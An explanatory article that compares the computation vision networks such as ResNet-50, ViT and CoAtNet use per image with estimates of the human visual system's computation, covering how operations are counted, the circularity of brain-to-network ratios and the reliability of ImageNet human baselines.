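# Comparing the inference compute of image recognition networks with the human visual system

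## What the comparison measures and who has made it

Image recognition networks are computer programs that take in a photograph and name what it shows. People do much the same when they glance at a scene and recognize a dog. Researchers have used this overlap to compare machine learning with brains. They count the arithmetic operations that a trained network needs for one image, estimate the computation that the retina or the visual cortex carries out in the same time, and divide one figure by the other.

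A network's compute can mostly be found by counting its operations. Estimating the brain's compute requires a long chain of assumptions, because neurons don't do arithmetic the way computers do and nobody has isolated a piece of cortex that only names objects. Much of the interest in the comparison has come from people who forecast AI progress and want to know how much computing power a machine would need to do what a brain does.

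### The arithmetic in a vision network

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a string of digits and an exponent, like scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

A trained network is a stack of layers, each with its own stored numbers, called weights. Nearly all of its computation consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and it counts as 2 FLOP. Many papers report MACs as "FLOPs", which makes a network appear to use half as much compute as it does.

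A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over every position in the image. A filter three pixels wide and three high, applied to the red, green and blue values of a colour photograph, takes 27 MACs, or 54 FLOP, to produce one number at one position. That number is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant. More filters then run over the resulting map of numbers, and so on through many layers, until the last layer gives a score for each category. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a common choice, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. In each layer, every patch takes in information from every other, so distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layer on, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches.

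A network's inference compute is the number of FLOP used in one forward pass, a single run of the trained network from pixels to scores. Training takes far more compute because it consists of an enormous number of such runs, with small corrections to the weights along the way. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of ResNet-152, a convolutional network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. The comparison with human vision uses only inference compute, so it leaves out childhood and evolution, the nearest biological equivalents of training.

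The compute for a network's forward pass is measured in FLOP per image, whereas estimates for brains are in FLOP per second. Comparing them requires choosing how many images per second the network should process. Carlsmith uses ten, which a vision scientist told him is a fairly widely accepted figure for how fast people can recognise pictures. At that rate, a network that needs 10⁹ FLOP per image uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

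### From the eye to the inferior temporal cortex

Light entering the eye falls on roughly 100 million photoreceptors in the retina, a thin sheet of neural tissue. Other cells in the retina do a good deal of processing on the photoreceptors' signals before about a million output neurons, the retinal ganglion cells, carry the results to the brain through the optic nerve. The signals then pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the visual cortex, as Carlsmith describes in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

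Visual signals first reach the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to simple local features such as lines and edges at particular angles. The signals pass to V2, then to V4, which neuroscientists have traditionally associated with colours and curves, and then to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage associated with whole objects. Together these areas make up the ventral stream.

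Convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex in that units in their early layers detect edges, and later layers build on them. In monkey experiments that Carlsmith reviews, researchers predicted how neurons fire using the internal layers of networks that had learned only to classify objects. The predictions accounted for about half of the explainable variation in V1 and in IT each. But unlike a network that only passes signals forward, the cortex also sends signals from later areas back to earlier ones, and in mice even the animal's own movements affect activity in V1.

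### What it can mean to give a brain a number of FLOP/s

The brain's compute can't be measured directly in FLOP/s, so Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform the brain's tasks equally well. He compares this to a person who wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one existing bridge. If it is brick, she can count the bricks. If it is steel, she can try to work out how many bricks would replace that much steel. Either way, she learns a number of bricks that is enough, but not the minimum.

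A brain estimate of this sort, if it is sound, is therefore an upper bound on the compute the task requires. The network's compute is also an upper bound. If a program recognises objects with a billion FLOP, then a billion is enough for its level of performance, but a better program may need fewer. So the comparison is between two sufficient amounts of compute, either of which may be more than the minimum.

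Carlsmith thinks the common phrase FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain covers several different ideas. It might mean the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any means, to perform them in a brain-like way, or to perform them with software that a realistic training process could produce. It might also rest on a looser analogy with engineered computers. The brain-like condition is especially imprecise because the answer depends on how much of the biology must be copied. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for emulating a whole human brain span seven orders of magnitude: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10²⁵ with their metabolism included. AI Impacts includes these figures in *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of published estimates.

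FLOP/s also leave out memory and bandwidth, which often limit real machines, so a computer with the right FLOP/s rating could still fail to do the job. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are ample.

The choice of task matters just as much. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head occupies a great many neurons and takes a computer a single FLOP, but this is very weak evidence about brains in general, which did not evolve to multiply. Carlsmith considers recognizing objects, such as predators and food, a better test of what neural tissue can do. These calculations often use vision for that reason and because machines became good at it early.

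### The mechanistic and functional methods

Carlsmith's report named the two main ways of arriving at a figure. In the mechanistic method, one estimates the number of synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) and how often neurons fire, then assigns a number of FLOP to each signal that arrives at a synapse. For the whole brain, Carlsmith takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 firings per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP each, the range becomes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He argues that this range also covers the processing that determines whether a neuron fires and, more tentatively, learning.

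The central question is how much cellular detail a model can leave out without losing performance. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary, while others start with the full biophysical complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a simplification is safe. In the present state of neuroscience, their conclusions depend heavily on where they start.

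The functional method starts from a program that can already do the job of some part of the nervous system. It takes the compute the program uses and scales it up according to that part's share of the whole. This doesn't require knowing what a synapse computes, but it does require knowing whether the program really does that part's job and how much of the tissue the job occupies. Carlsmith is uneasy about the question itself, which he compares to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It is not clear that even "at least a millionth" makes sense as an answer. He gives functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones.

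### The compute ratio, and how it can become circular

The cost of a vision network can enter the argument in two ways, which are easy to confuse because they use almost the same numbers. In the functional method the network's cost is the evidence and the brain's FLOP/s is the conclusion. In an efficiency benchmark the brain's FLOP/s has to come from somewhere else, and the conclusion is how the two compare. The result of the benchmark is the compute ratio:

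compute ratio = (brain region's FLOP/s × task share) ÷ (network's FLOP per image × images per second)

The task share is the fraction of the region's computation attributed to the task. A compute ratio above 1 means that the network uses less computation than the brain uses for the task. For example, if a synapse count gives a region 10¹³ FLOP/s and a tenth of this goes to recognising objects, a network running at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s has a compute ratio of 100.

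The problem arises when the region's FLOP/s figure itself came from the functional method, as in Carlsmith's middle estimate. He starts with EfficientNet-B2, a compact convolutional network, at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He multiplies by 100 to allow for the ways it falls short of human vision, which gives 10¹² FLOP/s, and supposes that comparable work takes up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. If the share is 0.1%, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

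Using that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to measure the network's efficiency only gives back the allowance that went into the estimate. A thousandth of 10¹⁵ is 10¹² FLOP/s, and dividing by the network's 10¹⁰ gives a compute ratio of 100, the same as the allowance. The task share and everything about the brain cancel out. Carlsmith's low and high estimates give ratios of 10 and 1,000 because those are the allowances he chose for them, and he says he more or less made up the 1,000. With no allowance, the ratio would be exactly 1 for any network. Using a different task share to convert back from the whole brain would make the ratio differ from the allowance, but only because of the mismatch between two guesses about the same quantity.

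Carlsmith avoids this mistake by using the networks' compute only to estimate the brain's, which is the functional method. A reader could still make it by taking a published figure for the brain without checking how its author derived it. An efficiency benchmark needs a brain figure that is independent of the network being tested, which in practice usually means a mechanistic estimate.

### From Moravec to biological anchors

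The roboticist Hans Moravec began to consider the question in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first estimated the brain's capacity at about 10¹² operations per second by counting switching events. In the mid-1980s he compared the retina with robot vision programs and scaled up by neuron count, which gave 10¹³. By the time of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he was scaling by volume, and his estimate had risen to 10¹⁴. Dividing his figure by the compute of a modern network would not be strictly circular, since he began from older, hand-written programs, but it would largely compare the network with those programs, scaled up by tissue size.

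K. Eric Drexler brought trained networks into the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He compared Google's Inception network with an assumed 1% of the visual cortex and made similar comparisons for speech and translation. From these he concluded that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. Drexler also reports a ratio, 100 for vision, that divides the capacity of that whole machine by the capacity of the whole brain, so it differs from the compute ratio. Because he uses no independent figure for the brain, his calculation is a version of the functional method, and a ratio of 100 is equivalent to estimating the brain's capacity at 10¹³ FLOP/s.

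Carlsmith followed in 2020 with the EfficientNet-B2 calculation, which he treated as weak evidence that his mechanistic range was not much too low. The same year, his colleague Ajeya Cotra circulated her draft report on "biological anchors", a framework that forecasts transformative AI (AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's) from estimates of the computation that brains and evolution have performed. To support the link between brains and machines, she claimed that computer vision models are about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of compute. In 2021 Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern who posted on the forum LessWrong as guicost, tested that claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*. She compared how well bees and a network learn image categories from very few examples, and found them roughly level in accuracy,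 with the network apparently using far less compute. A later LessWrong calculation compared CoAtNet-7, a much larger image classifier, with V1 alone, a choice meant to be conservative. Its author then listed what else the visual cortex does and conceded that no existing algorithm does everything the region does.

Cotra's framework shows why forecasters cared about the exchange rate. Moravec had mainly wanted to know when affordable hardware would reach the brain's level, whereas Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Most of her answer depends on the brain's FLOP/s. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, she used six anchors to estimate the training compute. One multiplies the brain's rate by the 32 years from birth to maturity, about a billion seconds, so a tenfold error in the rate becomes a tenfold error in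 the total. Four more assume that a transformative model would use roughly as much compute to run as a brain does for the same amount of experience. She gives these five anchors 80% of the weight. The sixth counts computation over the whole of evolution and starts instead from the nervous system of a nematode worm.

An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s does not determine how much computation a machine would need to do the same work, though. The machine might need a hundredth as much or a hundred times as much, and the forecast has to include some estimate of that ratio. Nobody can measure the ratio for a transformative model that does not yet exist, but for vision, researchers can at least compare working networks with a well-studied part of the nervous system.

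## Counting the operations a vision network uses

Anyone who knows the sizes of a network's layers can work out its inference compute by hand. Published figures for the same network still differ, mostly because people count in different units or use images of different sizes.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of maps and produces another stack. Each map, or channel, holds one number for every position in the image, and a colour photograph has three channels. Each output number takes one MAC for every value under the filter, across all the input channels. The layer repeats this at every position and for every output channel, so its cost is:

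MAC = kernel area × input channels × output channels × output positions

The kernel area is the number of positions that the filter covers in one channel.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from Microsoft Research, is a convenient example because *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) lists the size of every layer. The first layer slides 64 filters, each seven by seven, over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The filters move two pixels at a time, so each output map measures 112 by 112. The layer therefore uses 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 × 112 × 112, or about 118 million MAC, which is 236 million FLOP.

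A typical layer a little further on has three-by-three filters, 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 56-by-56 maps, and it uses 116 million MAC. In the next stage, the maps shrink to 28 by 28 and the channels double to 128. A layer there also uses 116 million MAC, because it has a quarter as many positions and four times as many pairs of input and output channels. Kaiming He and colleagues chose these sizes to keep the computation per layer constant as the maps shrink.

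The number of weights varies between layers, though. The 56-by-56 layer has about 37,000 weights and uses each of them at 3,136 positions. The corresponding layer in the last stage has 2.4 million weights and uses each at only 49 positions, so both layers do the same number of multiplications. The number of weights, the usual measure of a network's size, can therefore be a poor guide to its compute. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, collected both figures for many image classifiers and found a correlation of 0.77 among convolutional networks. Among transformers, which use nearly every weight once per patch, it was 0.99.

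ResNet-50 as a whole uses 3.8 billion "FLOPs" per image according to He and colleagues, who use the term to mean multiply-adds. Each multiply-add is two operations, so the network uses 7.6 billion FLOP per image. *ResRep* (2020), a paper on trimming convolutional networks, gives 4.09 billion multiply-adds for the ResNet-50 in torchvision, a widely used software library, so two networks with the same name can evidently differ in compute by 8%. These totals leave out small steps such as adding the output of one layer to that of an earlier one, which take very little compute compared with the multiplications.

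### Transformer layers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's vision transformer in three sizes. The smallest is called ViT-B/16 when it uses the usual patch size of 16 pixels. It turns each of the 196 patches in a 224-by-224-pixel image into a list of 768 numbers, called a token, and adds one extra token that it later uses to predict the category. The 197 tokens then go through 12 layers of identical shape.

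Each layer starts by computing three new lists from every token, which engineers call its query, key and value. It compares every query with every key to get a score for each pair of tokens, and uses the scores as weights in an average of the values. This is how information travels between patches. Another multiplication mixes the result. Finally each token goes separately through a small two-layer network that expands it to 3,072 numbers and compresses it back to 768. With N for the number of tokens and D for the length of each, the costs are:

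| Step | MAC | ViT-B/16, 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values | 3ND² | 349 million |
| Comparing queries with keys | N²D | 30 million |
| Averaging the values | N²D | 30 million |
| Mixing the result | ND² | 116 million |
| Two-layer network | 8ND² | 930 million |
| Whole layer | 12ND² + 2N²D | 1,454 million |

Twelve layers use 17.4 billion MAC. Turning the pixels into tokens adds 0.1 billion, for a total of about 17.6 billion MAC, or 35 billion FLOP.

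Dosovitskiy and colleagues put the compute for training ViT-B/16 at 2.24 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for seven passes over 303 million images. Training on an image takes about three times as much compute as classifying it, because working out the corrections to the weights takes twice as much as the forward pass (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*). Dividing the training total by 7, by 303 million and by 3 gives 35 billion FLOP to classify one image, which matches the count by hand.

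The N²D terms grow fastest with resolution. If the image doubles in width and height, N goes up fourfold, so the ND² terms go up fourfold and the N²D terms sixteenfold. But the N²D terms make up only 4% of each layer's operations at 224 by 224 pixels and 11% at 384 by 384. They would reach half at about 4,600 tokens, or an image nearly 1,100 pixels on a side. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues timed their networks on one of Google's chips, the steeper growth was barely visible, and only in the largest models at the largest image sizes.

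At ordinary resolutions, the number of operations in both convolutional and transformer networks grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, or slightly faster. *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a network that combines convolution and transformer layers, run at three image sizes. Increasing the image from 224 to 384 pixels on a side tripled the number of operations and raised accuracy from 84.1% to 85.7%. Increasing it again to 512 pixels nearly doubled the number of operations and added 0.2 points of accuracy.

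### What published networks cost

These accuracies come from ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers. A network learns from 1.28 million labelled photographs and then sorts 50,000 new ones into 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of new photographs for which the network's first choice matches the label.

Operation counts from different papers can be compared only after checking what each paper counted. Desislavov and colleagues report FLOP, counting a multiply-add as two operations. *ResRep* counts multiply-adds (MACs). Dai and colleagues label their counts "FLOPs", but their table lists 364 billion for ViT-L/16, a larger vision transformer with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token, at 512 by 512 pixels. The formula above gives 362 billion MACs for the same network and image size, so the counts for their own networks are very probably also in MACs and need doubling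 to convert them to FLOP.

| Network | Input (pixels) | Top-1 accuracy | Count | Source of count | FLOP per image | FLOP/s at 10 images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 224 × 224 | 56.5% | 1.42 billion FLOP | Desislavov and colleagues | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 224 × 224 | 76.2% | 4.09 billion MAC | *ResRep* | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| EfficientNet-B1 (2019) | 240 × 240 | 79.1% | 1.40 billion FLOP | Desislavov and colleagues | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
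| ViT-B/16 (2020) | 384 × 384 | 84.0% | 55.5 billion MAC | formula above | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| ViT-L/16 (2020) | 512 × 512 | 87.8% | 364 billion MAC | Dai and colleagues | 7.3 × 10¹¹ | 7.3 × 10¹² |
| CoAtNet-0 (2021) | 224 × 224 | 81.6% | 4.2 billion MAC | Dai and colleagues | 8.4 × 10⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| CoAtNet-2 (2021) | 224 × 224 | 87.1% | 15.7 billion MAC | Dai and colleagues | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹¹ |
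| CoAtNet-7 (2021) | 512 × 512 | 90.9% | 2,586 billion MAC | Dai and colleagues | 5.2 × 10¹² | 5.2 × 10¹³ |

CoAtNet-7 uses about 3,700 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B1 and classifies 12 more photographs correctly in every hundred. Most of the extra compute adds little accuracy, since CoAtNet-2 comes within four percentage points of CoAtNet-7 with less than a hundredth of the compute. EfficientNet-L2, a much larger relative of B1, reached 90.2% in 2021 with 1,040 billion FLOP by Desislavov and colleagues' count. That is 0.7 points below CoAtNet-7, with a fifth of the compute. The compute ratio between a network and the human visual system therefore changes by more than three orders of magnitude depending on which network's accuracy one treats as equal to a person's.

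Some of the accuracy comes from extra training images. CoAtNet-2 and the two ViTs were pretrained on datasets larger than ImageNet, and CoAtNet-7 was pretrained on about three billion images. This increases training compute but not inference compute, since a forward pass takes the same number of operations whatever values the weights have.

For transformers too large to appear in the table, multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens gives a quick estimate. A vision transformer with 22 billion weights, the size of Google's ViT-22B, would use about 5.6 trillion MAC, or 11 trillion FLOP, on an image split into 256 patches. That is only about twice CoAtNet-7's figure, because CoAtNet-7, though smaller, processes far more pixels.

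These figures are all upper bounds on the compute needed to reach 80% or 90% accuracy, so networks released after 2021 can only lower them.

### Choosing the number of images per second

The last column of the table uses ten images a second, a rate Carlsmith took from a vision scientist. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, Gunnar Zarncke's LessWrong post comparing CoAtNet-7 with V1, uses the same rate without giving a reason.

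The figure is meant to describe how many separate pictures a person can recognise in a second, not how long one recognition takes. V1 can start on a new image while IT is still processing the last one, so a person might need 150 milliseconds for each picture and still recognise ten a second. Dividing one second by the time for a single recognition would therefore underestimate the rate.

There are arguments for rates other than ten images a second. People move their eyes about three times a second, so a network that processed one image per glance would need only three. A network that kept up with ordinary video would need 30 or 60. EfficientNet-B1 would use 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s at three images a second and 8 × 10¹⁰ at 60, so the compute ratio would be 20 times lower at the higher rate. The high end is hard to defend, because successive video frames are nearly identical and a program designed for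 video could reuse much of its work. Ten images a second is within a factor of about three of the low end and six of the high end, so the frame rate matters much less than the choice of network.

The convention assumes that the network is always processing images. A network with no image to process uses no operations, whereas the cortex keeps firing even when there is nothing new to recognise. A rate of ten images a second corresponds to a person looking at a rapid stream of pictures, so the comparison favours the brain for most of an ordinary day.

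### How fast the cost has fallen

AlexNet's success in 2012 started the wave of interest in deep networks. Seven years later, EfficientNet-B1 used almost the same number of operations and scored 79.1%, compared with AlexNet's 56.5%. Desislavov and colleagues found that the most accurate network of each year needed exponentially more compute than its predecessors, but that within a couple of years someone usually published a network with similar accuracy that needed much less.

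Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the second of these trends at OpenAI. ShuffleNet, a network designed to use little compute, matched AlexNet's accuracy five years later with 18 times less inference compute. EfficientNet-B0 matched ResNet-50 after three and a half years with ten times less. They estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved about every 15 months in the first case and every 13 in the second. They describe this as a shallow investigation and caution that they had few data points for inference.

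Their better-known result is that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's level fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. The rate is similar, but only a factor of two of that saving carries over to inference. EfficientNet-B0, which set the 44-fold record, used half as much compute per image as AlexNet, and the rest of its saving came from needing 22 times fewer passes through the training images.

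Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated a faster rate of improvement for training, also on ImageNet. They fitted a statistical model to the accuracy, training compute and training data of published networks, and inferred that better algorithms halve the compute required every nine months. Their 95% confidence interval, 4 to 25 months, includes the earlier estimate.

They also showed how much such a rate depends on the accuracy held fixed. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%. An old design might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach 88%, so any newer network that does so appears to reduce compute enormously. The same problem presumably affects inference, which is a reason not to apply the 15-month figure, which holds at AlexNet's modest accuracy, to a network as accurate as CoAtNet-7.

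A ratio of brain compute to network compute therefore needs a date. Dividing the same estimate for a brain region by the compute of AlexNet in 2012, and then by that of the equally accurate ShuffleNet in 2017, would give a ratio 18 times higher the second time. Two pairs of networks from the 2010s are weak evidence that this trend continued. If the compute needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy had kept halving every 13 months after 2019, it would have fallen by a further factor of nearly 90 by 2026.

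### Common mistakes in the count

The most frequent error is reading a MAC count as FLOP, which doubles the compute ratio. Zarncke copied CoAtNet-7's figure as 2,600 billion FLOP. If it is a MAC count, his estimate for the whole brain should be 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s instead of 8 × 10¹⁵. Carlsmith's figure of 10⁹ FLOP per image for EfficientNet-B2 probably has the same error, since the next smaller model, EfficientNet-B1, uses 1.4 billion. He was working in orders of magnitude, so a factor of two barely affects his argument.

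Confusing MACs with FLOP matters more when comparing networks with each other. Dai and colleagues' table lists 5,160 billion operations for ViT-G/14, a giant transformer. That network has 1.84 billion weights and processes 1,370 tokens at the table's resolution, which requires about 2.5 trillion MACs, or 5 trillion FLOP. The row is therefore almost certainly in FLOP, while the neighbouring rows are in MACs. As a result, CoAtNet-6, which has the same accuracy, appears to use 3.4 times less compute than ViT-G/14, but the factor is about 1.7 when both are in the same units.

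People also pair an accuracy from one setting with a compute figure from another. The accuracies that Dosovitskiy and colleagues list for ViT-B/16 come from images of 384 by 384 pixels, whereas the familiar figure of 17.6 billion MAC applies to 224 by 224. Pairing them understates the compute needed for that accuracy by a factor of three. A similar mistake can happen with ResNet-50. Kaiming He and colleagues report an error rate of 22.85%, but they obtained it by averaging the network's results over ten crops of each photograph. This takes about 76 billion FLOP per photograph, ten times the compute of one forward pass.

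A count of operations also ignores numerical precision, meaning how many digits each number has. Engineers often run networks with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which leaves the count unchanged but reduces the circuitry each operation needs. By the schoolbook method, multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes a sixteenth as many single-digit products as multiplying two 32-bit ones. Two networks with equal FLOP counts can therefore have quite different hardware requirements, and manufacturers quote much higher speeds for their chips at low precision than at high. Hernandez and Brown mention lower precision among the gains their figures leave out.

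The last error comes from using those quoted speeds instead of adding up the layers. Multiplying a chip's peak speed by the time a network takes to run overstates the network's compute, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. When Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a training run's compute from its duration, they also multiply by a utilisation rate, which they often assume is 0.3. If a chip with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s takes a millisecond to classify an image, the peak speed implies 100 billion FLOP, but at 30% utilisation the network used only 30 billion. Treating the chip's peak as the network's own FLOP/s is a far bigger mistake. EfficientNet-B1 needs 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, so that chip's peak would overstate its compute by a factor of about 7,000.

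## Deciding when a network matches human object recognition

The compute ratio can change more than a thousandfold depending on which network one accepts as matching human object recognition. Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2 because it reaches about 95% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which he called roughly human-level. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses matches the photograph's label. The human accuracy figure behind this comparison comes from one person, who spent about a minute on each photograph.

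### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that AlexNet won in 2012 and compares its entrants with people. The researchers built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and asked annotators to pick five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that a suitable category existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who had practised.

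The first annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 new ones, with five picks for each. The picks missed the right label 5.1% of the time. GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same photographs. The second annotator practised on only 100 photographs and got 12.0% of 258 wrong, in nearly half of those cases by overlooking the right category. The human error rate therefore depended on who did the labelling and how long they had practised. The first annotator's error rate also has a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point either way, because the sample was only 1,500 photographs.

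The person and the network also made different kinds of errors. Confusions between similar animals made up 37% of the first annotator's errors, which is unsurprising in a test with about 120 breeds of dog, but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Another 24% of the annotator's errors came from not knowing that a category existed. GoogLeNet often missed small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which the annotator never did.

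In early 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, to their knowledge the first published result to beat the human figure. They added that this did not mean machines were better at recognising objects in general. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives 5% as the error rate of a trained human, with fewer qualifications.

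### What better labels changed

ImageNet attaches one label to each photograph, even if the picture shows a desk, a laptop and a coffee mug. Someone who names the mug is marked wrong if the label is "desk". Allowing five guesses helps with this problem but makes other photographs too easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, for example, so a network that can only tell that an animal is a turtle can name all five and be marked correct.

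Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, replaced both measures with multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess and accepts any category that appears in the picture. Three of them reviewed every distinct answer that 72 networks gave for about 40,000 photographs. Then five of the researchers trained for two months, with a 400-page guide and advice from a dog-show judge, and labelled 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, compared with 84.2% for ResNet-50 and 95.5% for the best network. All five scored well above the networks from early 2015, which undermines the first claims of superhuman accuracy.

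The same people labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure. The people's scores changed by less than one point, while the networks' scores fell by five to eight points. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both sets, and the best network scored 95% on the old photographs and 89% on the new ones.

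Networks overtook the best labeller within about two years. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a three-billion-weight vision transformer made on 20,000 photographs. They judged that 298 were correct, unclear or the fault of a bad label. With the labels corrected, the transformer scored 97.8% on the photographs that people had also labelled, and another network, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6%, compared with 97.4% for the best person. On inanimate objects, that person was still ahead of Greedy Soups, by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one photograph.

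Some of the remaining mistakes were ones hardly anyone would make, such as calling a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The reviewers found that the three-billion-weight network made 155 such mistakes, or about 0.8% of the photographs.

By 2025 human-level scores on this test were common. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) tested hundreds of networks from a public library against the same human results. Of these, 111 scored within the human confidence interval and four, all from the EVA family of vision transformers, scored above it.

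Russakovsky and colleagues found that about 0.3% of the original labels in their sample were wrong, but a later study found about 12% wrong across the whole standard test. In that study, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 photographs, with suggestions from AI models. They also found that 3.8% of the photographs contained no object from any of the 1,000 categories.

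If the new labels are right, anyone who names only what is in the picture can score at most about 88% top-1 accuracy on the old labels. CoAtNet-7 scores 90.9%, so it must be reproducing some of the dataset's mistakes, which it could have learned from similar mistakes in the labels of the training photographs. Volkov and colleagues' figures imply the same about EVA-02, the most accurate network they tested. Its two overall scores are consistent only if it gave the old, wrong label for at least 1,300 of the roughly 4,150 photographs that were mislabelled but did contain an object from one of the categories. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had already reported a similar result for photographs of several objects. In nearly a third of them, the label was not what people considered the main object, yet networks still predicted the label fairly well.

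I would therefore give little weight to the last few points of top-1 accuracy, which account for most of CoAtNet-7's compute.

This problem is worse in tests made up of difficult photographs. ImageNet-Hard collects images that networks get wrong, and a good network is marked wrong when an image's label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated that 36% to 44% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong, so a low score on it is weak evidence of how a network compares with a person.

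General-purpose AI models that accept images still do worse on ImageNet than networks built for classification. On the corrected labels, GPT-5.4 scored 77.6% and EVA-02 91.4%. Part of the gap comes from the test format, because a chatbot has to produce one of 1,000 exact names. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that multiple-choice tests overstate these models' accuracy, and that scores fell by 10 to 15 points when the wrong options were easy to confuse with the right one. They also re-examined photographs on which GPT-4o and their own trained annotators had disagreed, showing the annotators both answers without saying whose they were. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. GPT-4o is therefore competitive with a trained person on difficult photographs, but OpenAI hasn't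 published the model's size, so nobody outside the company can count its FLOP.

### Recognition at a glance

All these human scores came from people with unlimited viewing time. Neuroscientists usually define core object recognition more narrowly, as naming the main object after a glance of about 200 milliseconds or less.

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on this narrower task, with 16 broad categories. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, a meaningless pattern that interrupts further processing. According to Carlsmith, the networks were over five percentage points more accurate than people on undistorted photographs like those the networks were trained on. People generally did better than the networks on altered photographs.

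ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, exposed a similar weakness using undistorted photographs of household objects, taken at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Networks did 40–45% worse on it than on other tests. By 2020 BiT-L, a large convolutional network from Google, had reached 80% accuracy on it when allowed five guesses per image. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, a 2021 paper from Geirhos's group, reported that the best networks had caught up with people on most kinds of altered image, though they still tended to fail on different images than people did.

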